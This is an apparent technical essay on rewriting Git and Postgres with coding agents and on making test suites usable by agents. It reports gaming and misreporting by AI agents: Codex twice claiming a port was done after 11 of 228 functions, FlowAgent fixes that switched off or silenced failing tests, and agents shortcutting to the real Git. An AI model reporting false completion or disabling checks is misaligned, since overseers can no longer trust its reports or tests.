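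A harness can also have the opposite fault and pass every program. Testing the original Git would not reveal this, because Git should pass anyway. A team can check for it by testing a deliberately useless program, such as one that stops with an error whatever the command. That program should fail nearly every test except some that expect an error.

Making the harness read-only for the agents would probably have prevented the April fault. The script that ran the tests was in the same repository as the code, where any agent could change it. But a harness for a rewrite needs changes as the work proceeds, and an agent repaired this one in June. A practical compromise is to let agents propose changes to the harness and accept them only if the original Git still passes the tests.

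The project seems to have moved towards comparing Grit with the original Git. On docs.rs, *grit-lib 0.5.0*, a documentation page for Grit's library, describes the library's behaviour as validated against Git's own test suite. The page for a later version, *grit-lib 0.5.24*, describes tests written in Rust and cross-checked against the Git installed on the machine. This makes the original Git an oracle, as GCC was for Anthropic's compiler. It also means Grit's code could call a real Git again, so the tests have to make sure that only the checks use it.

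### Containers, builds and task lists

Some of the project's trouble came from using Git to build a replacement for Git. Each cloud agent worked in its own container and used that container's Git to send its finished code to the shared repository. Some tests changed the environment so that the container tried to use Grit instead, or damaged the stored login details that Git needed. The agent could then finish its task but couldn't send the code to the repository.

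Chacon never fully worked out how the tests did this. For many agents, Chacon had to open a terminal in the container and send the code by hand, sometimes for a change of three lines. Running the tests in a second, disposable container should avoid the problem. If Grit were the only version of Git in that container, this would also block the shortcut of passing commands to the original Git.

Chacon ran agents on a laptop, a desktop Mac and a rented server, and all three ran short of memory or processor time when several agents compiled Rust at once. If one build keeps all of a machine's cores busy for two minutes, eight builds started together will each take about 16 minutes. If the builds also need more memory than the machine has, it starts moving data to and from the disk, which slows everything down much further.

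Builds count as set-up time, so on a single machine extra workers can add more set-up time than they save in testing. Chacon's agents were usually good at finding out why a machine had slowed down, but the cause kept changing. Chacon suggests that planning the machines in advance, as Anthropic did with its containers, might have been better.

The agents also needed a shared task list. Chacon mostly used a plan file with checkboxes and found it messy, perhaps partly because every agent had to edit the same file. Carlini's agents, by contrast, each claimed a task by adding a separate file. Changing direction was even harder, because Chacon had to pause the agents, merge their work, revise the plan and restart them.

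Chacon thinks an online issue tracker would probably have coordinated the work better, but it is slower and requires every agent to have a network connection and a login. Near the end, Chacon switched to Ticgit, a ticket system that keeps the task list on the local machine and syncs it through Git. Handing over unfinished work was difficult throughout because the agents ran on several machines and came from several companies.

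### Ways of dividing the work

Chacon tried several ways of running the agents, partly to save money. At first Chacon used a program called OpenClaw to direct Claude Code agents remotely while travelling. Later approaches divided the work by test file or by family, a group of test scripts whose numbers start with the same digit. Family 0 covers the absolute basics, family 1 the basic commands for Git's database, family 4 the commands that show differences between files, and family 9 the extra tools.

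| Approach | Typical task | Chacon's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code through OpenClaw | Varied | Easy to steer remotely, but unreliable, and cost about $8,000 in a week |
| Many short-lived Cursor cloud agents | One test file each | Probably did most of the work, but needed a lot of manual merging |
| Cursor's long-running "grind mode" | One family of tests | Chacon's favourite; a day's run could produce 100 commits (saved changes) |
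| Goal modes in Codex and Claude Code | Work until a stated goal is met | Slower; Codex kept going, while Claude often seemed to get stuck |
| Claude's dynamic workflows | One family, split among many agents | Finished the last few percent, but could overload the machine |

One test script is a natural unit for a short task. A script contains about 30 tests on average and is hard to divide further, because later tests often rely on files that earlier ones created. Short tasks also suited a cheaper model, composer-2 from the code editor company Cursor, which Chacon credits with almost half of the project.

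With test families, one agent handles related commands and a person has fewer pieces to merge. Chacon could ask for every test in family 1 to pass and come back a day later. The dynamic workflows combined families with parallel work, and one ran 70 agents for 22 hours. These workflows ran last, when few tests still failed, so their results are hard to compare with those of the other approaches.

Chacon's main advice is to have agents write Git's most basic commands first, then the most important commands that depend on them, and so on. Chacon would have worked in this order personally, and telling agents to do the same produced better results than telling them to take the next test file and keep going. The formatting of differences between files could wait until the end, because hardly anything else uses it. Whenever Chacon abandoned this order and tried to run many agents without thinking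 the steps through, the project got bogged down.

A plausible reason is that many of Git's tests depend on the same commands. A test of merging, for example, first has to create a repository, add files and save versions, so a fault in any of those commands makes it fail. If a test uses five commands that each work 90% of the time, and their faults are independent, it passes 59% of the time. At 99% per command, it passes 95% of the time. Repairing the shared commands first therefore makes many tests pass at once.

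An agent that takes the next failing test may instead work around the fault only in its assigned command. Other agents may hit the same fault through other tests and each write a different workaround. Something similar happened when Carlini's sixteen agents tried to compile the Linux kernel and all hit the same bug in their own compiler.

The test families run roughly from basic commands to specialised ones, so their order is a partial guide to what to build first, but it doesn't match the dependencies exactly. For example, the tests for showing differences, which Chacon would leave until late, come before the tests for fetching other people's changes. Someone who knows the program still has to decide which parts the rest depend on.

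Chacon's account is one person's experience, without a control. The models, the scaffolds and the size of the tasks changed along with the order of the work, and each approach started from a different state of the code. The broken harness may also have made parallel work in April look worse than it was. A fair comparison would need two teams of agents with the same starting code, model and budget, differing only in whether they build up from the basic commands or work on the next failing test.

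## pgrust: rewriting Postgres and stalling at 96%

Between April and June 2026, Michael Malis tried four times to rewrite Postgres in Rust, mostly with coding agents. Postgres is a widely used open-source database with about a million lines of C code, developed over nearly 40 years. Malis had spent years running a Postgres installation with over a petabyte of data and had written dozens of articles about Postgres internals. He wanted a Rust version because he expected that agents could add features to it more safely than to C code.

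Postgres's official regression suite has about 230 SQL files containing about 46,000 queries, an average of about 200 per file. The test harness runs each file, compares its output with a stored copy of the correct output, and fails the whole file if one line is wrong. Malis used a less strict measure, the share of individual queries that gave the right output.

*Postgres in Rust*, on Malis's blog malisper.me, gives the history of all four attempts:

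| Version | Method | Reported cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| pgrust-og | One feature at a time, guided by the tests | $1,600 | 96% of queries after about four weeks, then a stall |
| c2rust version | Mechanical translation from C | Not reported | 100%, in code that agents couldn't clean up |
| pgrust-idiomatic | One module at a time | About $50,000 | All modules written, but they didn't fit together |
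| pgrust-fabled | One module at a time, with connections checked early | About $50,000 | 100% |

The $1,600 covered eight Codex subscriptions for a month. The later versions used far more tokens than subscriptions allow, so the costs aren't a fair comparison of the methods.

### Feature by feature to 96%

Malis started by pointing OpenAI's Codex at the Postgres source code and asking it to explain each main component. Codex then built a small version of each one in Rust. According to an earlier malisper.me post, *pgrust*, the new database could run real queries in a little over three hours. After two weeks it had 250,000 lines of code and passed a third of the suite.

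From then on, Malis mostly chose work by looking for test files that still failed and starting an agent on each. Codex could often get half the tests for a large feature to pass in one go. But adding comments to tables, a small feature, took it longer than adding most of the JSON support. Malis says this is because a small feature often requires changes to existing code, while a large new one can be mostly separate from it.

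On the first day with several agents, they wrote tens of thousands of lines in two to three hours, and merging took another two hours. Malis then had the agents merge small slices of work, running only some of the tests before each merge. This was quick but kept breaking the shared code, and agents often spent a couple of hours at the end of the day repairing it. Like Carlini, Malis solved this by automatically checking every change before it reached the shared code.

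Malis reported in another post on malisper.me that by late April, when the pass rate had reached 67%, the agents were spending more time waiting for builds and tests than for the model. Compiling the parser, the part that reads SQL, took about half of each build. Moving the parser's generated code into a separate unit cut the time to rebuild everything else from 60 seconds to 36. At a thousand rebuilds a day, that would save 6.7 hours of machine time.

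The long waits also made Codex's fast mode less worthwhile. It cost twice as much and ran about 50% faster. If the model accounts for two minutes of a five-minute cycle, that saves 40 seconds, or 13% of the cycle. Malis switched fast mode off and ran more agents instead.

### Why the remaining tests were out of reach

In the same post, Malis said progress was speeding up and each additional passing test took fewer tokens than before. One day's work had added 90,000 lines and raised the pass rate from 57% to about 67%. Malis thought progress was speeding up because the core systems were in place and the remaining work was small and specific, and saw no reason the project couldn't get close to 100% that week.

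pgrust reached 96% in early May and then slowed almost to a halt, with about 1,800 queries left. The main obstacle was the tests of the planner, which compares different ways of reading and joining tables to answer a query and picks the one it expects to run fastest. Postgres's planner has about 50,000 lines of intricate logic.

Malis illustrates the problem with a query that asks for the names of all users over 30. Both programs turn it into a plan made of nodes, but the plans have different shapes:

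- **Postgres:** one node, which scans table number 1, keeps the rows where age is over 30 and returns the name.
- **pgrust-og:** three nodes, one inside another. The innermost scans the table called "users", the next keeps the rows where age is over 30, and the outermost picks out the name.

Both plans return the same names, so a test that checks only the rows passes either way. But many planner tests use the EXPLAIN command, which prints the plan. To pass them, a program has to choose the same plan as Postgres and print it the same way.

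The difference also affected other parts of the code. A Postgres function that handles a table scan receives one kind of node, with or without a condition. In pgrust-og, the same function might receive a scan, a filter around a scan, or a projection (the node that picks out columns) around either of them. That makes four arrangements for one table and 16 for a join of two. Naming tables instead of numbering them also causes trouble when a query joins a table to itself. The two copies would have different numbers, but they have the same name, so the program needs another way to tell them apart.

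An agent could have fixed any one of these differences, but only by rewriting every function that used the nodes, including functions whose tests already passed. Malis found dozens of such differences. He also worried that replication and backups could have just as many that nobody had noticed. That worry seems to have influenced the decision to give up as much as the missing 4% did.

The cost per test did fall, but only for the tests that agents were passing at the time. That trend couldn't show what the planner tests would cost, because nobody had solved them yet. A random sample of the failures would have given a better forecast. When 67% of the queries passed, the 4% that later proved so hard made up about an eighth of the failures, so a sample of 50 failures would have contained about six of them. Someone who knew Postgres could have worked out what each one needed before spending another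 week on the easy ones.

Malis built the core systems first, which is Chacon's advice from Grit, and read their code thoroughly, but pgrust still stalled. The systems behaved correctly but were structured differently from Postgres, and the early tests couldn't detect that difference.

### A translation that passed everything

For the next version, Malis and a friend, Jason Seibel, used c2rust, an open-source program that translates C into Rust line by line. In two days, Seibel translated all of Postgres into 5.3 million lines of Rust. The result passed the whole regression suite and ran about as fast as the original. It could also work with existing Postgres extensions, which many users depend on.

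Almost all of this code was "unsafe", Rust's label for code where the programmer, not the compiler, must ensure memory is used correctly. C programs pass data as raw pointers (memory addresses), and c2rust keeps them. The translation therefore had few of the advantages Malis wanted from Rust.

Malis had expected Codex to clean up the code gradually, but converting a single function could take hours. Replacing a function's pointers with safe types means changing every function that calls it and every function it calls, and then their callers too. One conversion could spread to hundreds of functions. Malis and Seibel tried keeping both a safe and an unsafe version of each function, and they tried making only the inside of each module safe, but neither approach worked well.

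The regression suite was little help with this job because a program made entirely of unsafe code already had a perfect score. The score couldn't rise as the code improved, so the tests could only show when an agent had broken something.

### Eleven functions out of 228

Malis then created an empty codebase and had agents rewrite the translated code into it one crate at a time. A crate is Rust's unit of compilation, and c2rust had produced about a thousand of them, roughly one per C file. Malis wrote separate instructions for finding a crate whose dependencies were already finished, porting it, and auditing the result against both the translated code and the original C.

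Malis recognised from the start that the method was risky because the database wouldn't run until every crate was finished. Until then, the agents couldn't use the regression suite and had to rely on the compiler and the audits.

The rewrite went well until the agents reached the code for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. This crate had about 16,000 lines and 228 functions. Codex, running GPT-5.5, worked for five minutes, used 185,000 tokens and reported that it was done, but it had rewritten only 11 functions. Malis told it to continue until it had ported everything, and after another 334,000 tokens it again reported 11. Malis then spent about two days trying other approaches, including going function by function and having an expensive model correct a cheaper one's work.

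Anthropic then released dynamic workflows, the Claude Code feature that Chacon used to finish Grit. Claude assigned one agent to each of the crate's four files, several more to review and fix the code, and a final one to combine the parts. The agents finished all 228 functions in 30 minutes.

The length of the task may explain part of the difference. At a typical ten tokens per line, reading the whole crate takes about 160,000 tokens, so Codex may have used most of its first 185,000 tokens on reading. An agent with one of the four files has only about 4,000 lines to read. But Malis changed the model along with the workflow, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the improvement came from dividing the work.

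Malis looked through the finished code and asked Claude to confirm the number of functions. A short script that searched the new code for every function name in the old code would have been more reliable, though neither check would show that the functions work. The script is easy to run, and it could also have caught the agent's false "done" immediately, when only 5% of the task was complete.

### Ten thousand connections that didn't match

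With dynamic workflows, Malis often had more than 100 agents porting crates at once. In C, two files can call each other's functions, and Postgres does this a lot. Rust doesn't allow two crates to depend on each other, so the agents had to deal with these circular dependencies. For example, the executor, which carries out the plan, reads data through the storage system, and the storage system may need to report its progress to the executor.

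The agents got around this with what Claude called "seams". The storage crate declares an empty slot for the function it needs to call. When the database starts, it puts the executor's real function into that slot, so storage can call the executor without depending on its crate. Until then the slot is a placeholder, and the agent that writes it has to guess exactly what kind of data the real function will accept.

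The guesses often differed. Postgres has a type called Relation, which points to a description of a table. The agents translated it sometimes as a reference to that description, sometimes as a plain number, and sometimes as an object identifier. Each crate compiled because it was consistent with its own placeholders. When Malis finally asked Claude to connect everything, about ten thousand placeholders didn't match the functions they stood for.

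Rust's compiler would have rejected each mismatch as soon as an agent connected the two sides, but Malis left the connecting until the end, so the compiler couldn't catch the mismatches earlier. This resembles drift between a mock and the real component, except that many of the placeholders were probably wrong from the start.

Fixing one seam meant removing one of the competing types from all the code that used it, which was as hard as cleaning up the c2rust version. Malis tried for several days without success. Anthropic then released a stronger model, Claude Fable, but it couldn't fix the code either.

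### Connecting the modules early

Malis started again with Fable, giving it all the earlier versions and the notes on what had gone wrong with them. The agents still worked one crate at a time, but they now gave priority to crates that would fill existing seams, so that any mismatch would show up quickly. The audit instructions also listed more faults to look for, including seams that differed from the real functions.

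Ten thousand mismatches across about a thousand crates average about ten per crate. An agent that has just written a crate can fix ten without much trouble, because little other code depends on that crate yet.

Anthropic shut off access to Fable after about 50,000 lines, so Claude Opus wrote most of the rest. Malis ran the audits regularly and fixed problems as they appeared. Once all the code was in place, connecting the last seams took a little work, and fixing bugs took some more. The new version passed the entire regression suite and cost about as much as the version that failed.

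Connecting the parts early probably explains much of the new version's success, because it addressed the mismatches between parts that had stopped the previous version. But the agents could also consult the failed version's code, and Malis had more practice directing them.

### Translation or a better unit of work

Ruohang Feng founded Pigsty, a Postgres distribution, so he knows the subject well and has a business that depends on Postgres. His July 2026 review of the project, *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, argues that Malis's first version failed because it was a clean-room rewrite that discarded thirty years of accumulated behaviour, and that the final version succeeded because it was a translation that kept it. Odd-looking checks and steps in a surprising order often exist because something once went wrong, and a translation keeps many of them even if nobody remembers why they are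 there.

Some details in Feng's account don't fit. In a clean-room rewrite, the developers never see the original code, but Codex had the Postgres source from the first day. Feng also counts only two attempts, leaving out pgrust-idiomatic, another translation, which failed after costing about $50,000. His figure of 13 days for the successful version, from 12 to 24 June, covers only the final codebase, which Malis began after he had worked out the instructions and made the expensive mistakes.

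Malis blames how the work was divided. The first version went feature by feature, and the later ones went file by file. A feature such as JSON support cuts across many files, so an agent can arrange the code its own way. Each file has clear boundaries and a counterpart in the original, so the two can be audited side by side.

The two explanations overlap, because porting file by file is a way of translating. Both also fit the trouble with the planner, whose first version lacked the original's structure. But pgrust-idiomatic shows that copying each file's structure isn't enough when the agents use inconsistent types between files.

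### The Bun port

Malis got the idea of working file by file from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust that May. Sumner discloses in his retrospective, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used a pre-release version of Fable for much of the work.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite them, according to passages quoted in *rewriting bun in rust*, a discussion on the forum Tildes. He thought the least risky option was a mechanical port that changed as little behaviour as possible. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. The same suite could therefore test both versions, much as Postgres's SQL files can test a database written in any language.

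Before any agent wrote code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern in the Zig code into Rust. Claude then turned the discussion into a porting guide, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* A similar guide might have saved pgrust-idiomatic by giving every agent the same rule for translating Relation.

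*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news summary of the retrospective, reports that Bun's port from Zig to Rust took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. One agent wrote the code, two looked for mistakes and another applied the fixes. About 4% of the resulting code was unsafe, far less than c2rust had left in Postgres. Before the merge, the old test suite passed completely on six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped.

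Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, which the developers say they have fixed. The suite may have missed more, since that number includes only the faults somebody found. After the merge, the team put the code through 11 rounds of security review and started continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes.

Feng calls Bun the "control group" for pgrust and argues that ownership made the difference. Bun's developers translated their own program and kept the same users, tests and release process, while Malis translated other people's. The comparison is loose because the programs and languages also differ, but ownership does affect how quickly faults are found. By July the Rust version was running inside Claude Code, where Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program. Everyone else had to wait longer.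 Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists a series of missed release dates that began on 7 July and was still continuing on 17 August.

### What the Postgres suite leaves unchecked

Feng also examined whether pgrust's perfect score was genuine. He had Claude compare 18 of the project's test files with the official ones, byte for byte. All 18 matched, and none of the roughly 230 entries in the official test schedule was missing. He found no sign that anyone had changed the expected answers. His reservations concern how the public version ran the tests:

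- **One file at a time.** Postgres's own harness runs groups of files together, with around 20 sessions using the database at once. The public pgrust runner worked through them in series.
- **Disk-safety writes switched off.** A database normally forces each confirmed change onto the disk before it continues, so that a power cut can't erase it. The test server skipped this step.
- **No isolation tests by default.** These tests interleave the steps of several transactions to check that they don't interfere with one another. Running them required a separate copy of the Postgres source.
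- **No continuous testing.** Nothing in the public repository reran the suite after each change.

Skipping the disk-safety writes is normal for regression tests and makes them faster. Switching them back on would slow the tests down without checking much more, because the suite doesn't cut the power halfway through a write. A durability test has to interrupt writes this way, then restart the machine and look for missing data. malisper.me's *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests* reports that pgrust also passes the isolation tests. Feng objects that the standard command didn't run them.

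The lack of continuous testing matters more because pgrust changes so fast. Feng counted 7,103 commits in 13 days, or about 550 a day. At that pace, the program can change noticeably within a day, which makes earlier test results out of date.

Malis had already encountered the kind of bug that a serial run tends to miss. In the first version, one process could change data in memory just after another had written it to disk, so some changes never reached the disk. Sometimes a row was missing or an extra one appeared. To study such bugs, Malis had to repeat a test until the fault reappeared. If a timing fault appears in 1% of runs, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

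Postgres itself has had serious faults that its tests didn't catch. Feng mentions that until 2018, its developers had misunderstood for twenty years how Linux reports failed disk writes. Luu, in *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, links to several more bugs that Malis found in Postgres while testing pgrust, including wrong search results in JSON data and memory errors in the code that loads dictionaries. Luu, who knows Malis personally, takes the bugs as a sign of thorough testing. They also show the risk of using the original as the only oracle, because a faithful translation copies its bugs and comparing the two outputs can't reveal a mistake that both programs make.

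The suite also barely tests speed or compatibility with extensions. The version that passed every test was about eight times slower than Postgres and, unlike the c2rust version, didn't work with most existing extensions. Malis and Seibel spent another $200,000 on a faster version. A developer of the rival database ClickHouse, alexey-milovidov, disputes some of its results. In *Remove pgrust*, his proposal to delete pgrust from a public speed benchmark, he alleges that it used code written specifically for the benchmark's 43 queries. If he is right, those scores are a poor guide to how fast pgrust would run other queries.

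In October 2026, four months after the first full pass, Malis announced a new test release in *pgrust v0.4-beta*. The release still came with a warning not to use pgrust as the main database for data that must not be lost. Malis recommends keeping ordinary Postgres as the trusted copy and running pgrust beside it.

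## A thousand integration tests: parallel workers, hung processes and long logs

Most coding agents work on a company's own product rather than rewriting famous programs, and that product's tests can also become slow. Phoenix develops the web application Octospark mostly through coding agents, and describes speeding up its tests in *When Parallelism Makes Tests Slower*. The integration suite had 1,203 tests in 180 files. A full run took 92 seconds with about ten workers on a 16-core machine.

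Vitest, the JavaScript test harness that Octospark uses, also reports how long each phase took, added up over all the workers:

| Phase | Summed time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 329 s | 40% |
| Setting up each file | 258 s | 31% |
| Importing code | 154 s | 19% |
| Imitating a browser | 45 s | 5% |
| Converting source files | 42 s | 5% |

Phoenix found the parallel run barely faster than running the files one after another. The total of 828 seconds makes the time saved by ten workers look large, but each phase takes longer when workers compete for the same machine.

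### A fixed cost for every file

A test file has to load the code it uses before its first test can start. In Phoenix, Vitest gave every file a fresh copy of that code so that nothing left over from one file could affect another. As a result, every file had to load all its code from scratch.

In the web part of the suite, 71 files imported a shared test library to use a single helper function. The import also loaded a database client, tools for faking network traffic and all the library's prepared test data. Each import took about two seconds, or 144 seconds in all.

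The formula for suite time needs another term for loading time. If F files each take c seconds to load, then T = S + (F · c + N · t) / w. More workers divide the loading time as long as each has its own processor core. But loading code uses the processor, so once the cores are busy, another worker mostly slows down the others.

Phoenix changed the 71 files to import only the helper they needed, then went on to other causes of delay:

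| Change | What Phoenix measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import one helper instead of the whole library | Summed set-up, web tests | 199 s | 104 s |
| Load large modules only when a function needs them | Summed imports, API tests | 36.1 s | 29.4 s |
| Start 26 packages' unit tests with one command instead of 26 in turn | Unit suite, full run | 65 s | 18 s |
| Run 23 code checks side by side | Checking step | 2.85 s | 0.93 s |
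| Delete leftover database schemas | Integration suite, full run | 119 s | 69.7 s |
| Test only the packages an edit affects | Test run after a small edit | about 90 s | a few seconds |

These savings can't be added because they come from different suites and phases, and Phoenix gives no final time for the integration suite with every change in place. The first two rows save 102 seconds of summed time, which is only about ten seconds of a 92-second run when spread over ten workers.

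The unit tests improved more because their "parallel" script had been starting one package at a time, leaving most of the cores idle. Phoenix also tried storing downloaded packages in a remote cache, but this lengthened set-up from 36 seconds to five minutes because the packages were already on the machine's own disk.

Alchemy's *A Test Runner for Agents* (2026) describes the same loading overhead in a suite of more than 4,000 tests that create and delete real resources on cloud services. Every Vitest worker had to load a library with hundreds of modules. Alchemy's developers wrote a test harness that loads everything once, in a single process, and runs dozens of files at the same time. One process can handle that many because the tests spend most of their time waiting for the cloud services.

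### Where more workers stop helping

All of Octospark's web integration tests sent requests to the same server, which could open only ten database connections. The configuration allowed 150, but the code never passed that number on. If 160 requests arrive together and each needs a connection for the same length of time, ten connections serve them in 16 rounds.

In Phoenix's benchmark at that load, 71.7% of requests succeeded with ten connections. With 25, they all succeeded, and the server handled about 3.7 times as many requests per second while the database stayed nearly idle. The live product had the same limit, so the slow tests had exposed a real fault.

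Long waits also make tests fail, because many tests have deadlines. One Octospark test file made changes and then waited up to 15 seconds for the new data to appear on the page. That was long enough on a quiet machine, but under load the data sometimes arrived too late, and a different test in the file failed each time. A test that can both pass and fail on the same code is called flaky.

Many flaky tests depend on how busy the machine is. Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, ran the test suites of 52 open-source projects 300 times under each of several resource limits. For 46.5% of the flaky tests, the failure rate changed significantly when resources were scarce, and processor time mattered most. One test failed in 2 of 300 runs with four processor cores and in 80 of 300 with a tenth of a core.

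Even rare failures add up in a large suite. If each of 1,203 tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, about 70% of full runs will contain at least one false failure.

### What a random failure does to an agent

A programmer who knows that a test is unreliable reruns it, but an agent usually doesn't know the test's history. tianpan.co's *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans* (2026), a commentary without original measurements, describes how the agent may then edit unrelated code until the test happens to pass, and keep the useless edits because it takes them for the fix. It may also undo a correct change and try a worse one.

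Flaky tests were already a problem for automatic repair before language models. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) notes that a flaky test can make a repair program accept a patch that fixed nothing, or wrongly attribute a regression to a correct patch.

*Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) repeats Google's finding that flakiness caused 84% of the cases where a test went from passing to failing after new code had entered the shared repository. The share is probably much lower for an agent in the middle of an edit, since unfinished code causes many real failures.

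*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a Google agent that repairs failing tests before a developer's change enters the repository. It skips tests that Google knows to be flaky and tests that were already failing, and it stops after 30 minutes or 100 tool calls.

FlowAgent tried to repair 781,874 changes and found a fix that passed the tests for 54% of them. Passing fixes weren't always right. In an earlier trial on 195 failures, three experienced developers judged 67% of its fixes correct. Some fixes that developers later rejected had switched off the failing test or caught its error so that it could no longer fail.

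For an unclassified failure, tianpan.co recommends running the same test on the code from before the agent's change. This identifies tests that were already broken, but it is a poor check for rare flakiness. A test that fails once in a hundred runs will almost certainly pass on the old code, so the agent's change looks responsible. Rerunning the test on the new code is more useful here, because a pass and a failure on identical code show that the result is unstable.

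The agent's change may still be at fault, since it could have introduced a bug that appears only sometimes. According to tianpan.co, when the software company Kong had agents work on its 15 flakiest tests, two of the tests were revealing real bugs.

Phoenix wrote a file instructing agents that repair flaky tests to reproduce the failure under load, make the test wait for an event instead of a fixed time, and check the repair with five runs. Five runs can still miss a flaky test, since one that fails 10% of the time will pass all five 59% of the time. Phoenix also added automatic code checks that reject fixed waits, because an agent that has just removed one may write another in its next task.

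Agents may need such checks more than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used static analysis, which inspects code without running it, to find possibly flaky tests. It flagged tests written by agents at a rate of 0.435, compared with 0.301 for tests written by people. The agents handled random values and files less carefully.

### Hung and abandoned runs

An agent can start a test run, reach its time limit and move on while the tests keep running. Stopping the test command doesn't always stop the worker processes it created. Those workers can keep using memory, processor time and database connections for hours, slowing every later run.

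A run that stops early may not clean up after itself. Each Octospark test file creates its own schema, a separate set of tables in a shared database. Interrupted runs had left 2,217 of these schemas behind. The suite took 119 seconds with them in place and 69.7 seconds on the same code with a clean database.

A badly chosen time limit could make this worse. With a limit of 100 seconds, the run on the clean database would finish, but the slow run would stop early and leave more schemas behind, slowing the next run further. Phoenix's clean-up job had deleted only schemas more than 24 hours old, so Phoenix lowered the threshold to two hours.

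In *Bug*, a report on Google's AI developer forum, a user describes the opposite fault, in which an agent's tools listed finished commands as still running, some for more than six hours. The agent kept checking the status until the user cancelled the task. If the test harness writes its final result to a file, the agent can check that file to see whether the run has ended.

### Long logs and repeated work

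Alchemy's developers saw agents shorten test output to its last few lines to save space, even when instructed not to, and lose the one error they needed. In an example from Alchemy, a run of 173 tests produced a 118-kilobyte log, or roughly 30,000 tokens.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested whether the same model solves more tasks when the scaffold manages this text for it. (Lewis calls the scaffold a harness.) In the control condition, the model saw the whole conversation, and the run stopped when the context window was full. The other condition added a package of three measures:

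- Once the conversation fills half the window, the scaffold shortens old tool results. The newest four stay complete, while older ones keep only their beginning and end. In one run, this cut a result of 26,684 characters to 512.
- A detector looks for repeated failing commands, or repeated reading without an edit, and tells the model to try something else.
- Command safeguards correct the form of test commands, block forbidden commands and limit the output of set-up commands.

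Lewis ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B once per task in each condition:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Window, in tokens | Solved by control | Solved with package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |
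| FeatureBench | 183 | 47,104 | 2 | 3 |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 262,144 | 5 | 5 |

The package helped a great deal in a small context window but barely changed the number of tasks solved in a large one. On FeatureBench, where few solutions were complete, it raised the average share of target tests that passed from 11% to 20% in the small window and from 24% to 31% in the large one. Three other models also solved more of the 169 tasks with the package in the smallest window, although one of those gains, from 16 to 25, could be due to chance.

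With only one run per task, chance could affect the results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores on SWE-bench Verified differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. The 17-point gain in the smallest window is far larger than that, but the 6.5-point gain in the middle window is only slightly above the top of that range.

Lewis never tested the package's parts separately, so the results show only their combined effect. Shortening text probably mattered most, though. The scaffold shortened text in 140 of the 169 small-window runs, while the detector intervened in only 31. The package solved 34 tasks that the control didn't, so at least three of those successes came without the detector intervening. If interrupting repeated work helped a lot by itself, the package should also have shown some benefit in the large window.

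Part of the gain came from letting the model continue. With the smallest window, the package ran for 6,517 turns and 4.6 hours in total, while the control ran for 3,280 turns and 1.3 hours. The control also stops when its window is full, which makes it weaker than agents such as Cursor that summarise old text and continue.

Other evidence supports trimming old tool output without summarizing it. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that this halved the cost of an agent compared with no trimming, and that the agent solved about as many tasks as one using summaries written by a model.

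The case for interruptions is less certain. *Wink* (2026) examined a sample of stuck agents by hand and found that 39% of the recoveries were escapes from endless loops. Among the agents that didn't recover, 37% had ignored the correction.

### Requirements for a test set-up that agents can use

A time limit should be longer than the slowest healthy run. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* lists variables for the default and maximum time limits on shell commands, and an example in its newer documentation sets the default to five minutes. Alchemy's harness helps the agent see much sooner where a run may have hung. If no test finishes for ten seconds, it prints the names of the tests still running and how long each has taken.

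Memory limits need some slack too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 5.8% of tasks failed for infrastructure reasons when containers could use only the recommended resources. That rate fell to 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no limit. The model's success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

Each test run should have its own database, and something outside the run should delete that database, because an interrupted run can't. Runs that must share a machine should run one at a time. Four of Octospark's automatic test runs once tried to use the same database at once because the rule against simultaneous runs applied only within each branch of the code.

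Test output should be short, with more detail available if the agent needs it. Like Carlini's compiler tests, Alchemy's harness prints little and saves the details in a log file. It prints one line per test, adds the error and captured output if the test fails, and repeats all failures at the end. The repetition helps because Claude Code removes the middle of output that is too long, and that may include failures from early in a long run. The harness also prints the log's size, so the agent can decide whether to read the file or search it.

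Finally, a project that uses quick, partial test runs also needs full runs. Phoenix's agents test only the packages affected by their edits, plus the core API tests. If the script can't determine what changed, or if the change touches shared configuration or the test harness, it runs everything. The full suite also runs on a separate machine before any change is merged, which catches faults in packages the quick run skipped.

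## Kubernetes: an official suite that takes hours, and simulated clusters

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs in containers across many machines, which together form a cluster. A user describes the result they want, such as three copies of a web server. Kubernetes chooses a machine for each copy, starts the copy, connects it to the network and replaces it if it stops. It groups containers into pods, and all the containers in a pod run on the same machine.

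Many companies sell or host their own version of Kubernetes, and an official conformance suite checks that these versions behave alike. Kohn and Crickenberger's *Intro CNCF Kubernetes Conformance WG* reports more than 70 certified platforms about a year after certification began in November 2017. The tests check what a user of the cluster would see, so they need a live cluster. In an example from Kubernetes' own guide to the suite, a test runs a program in a pod and checks that its output appears in the pod's logs, which requires a machine to actually run the container.

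### Why a certified run takes two hours

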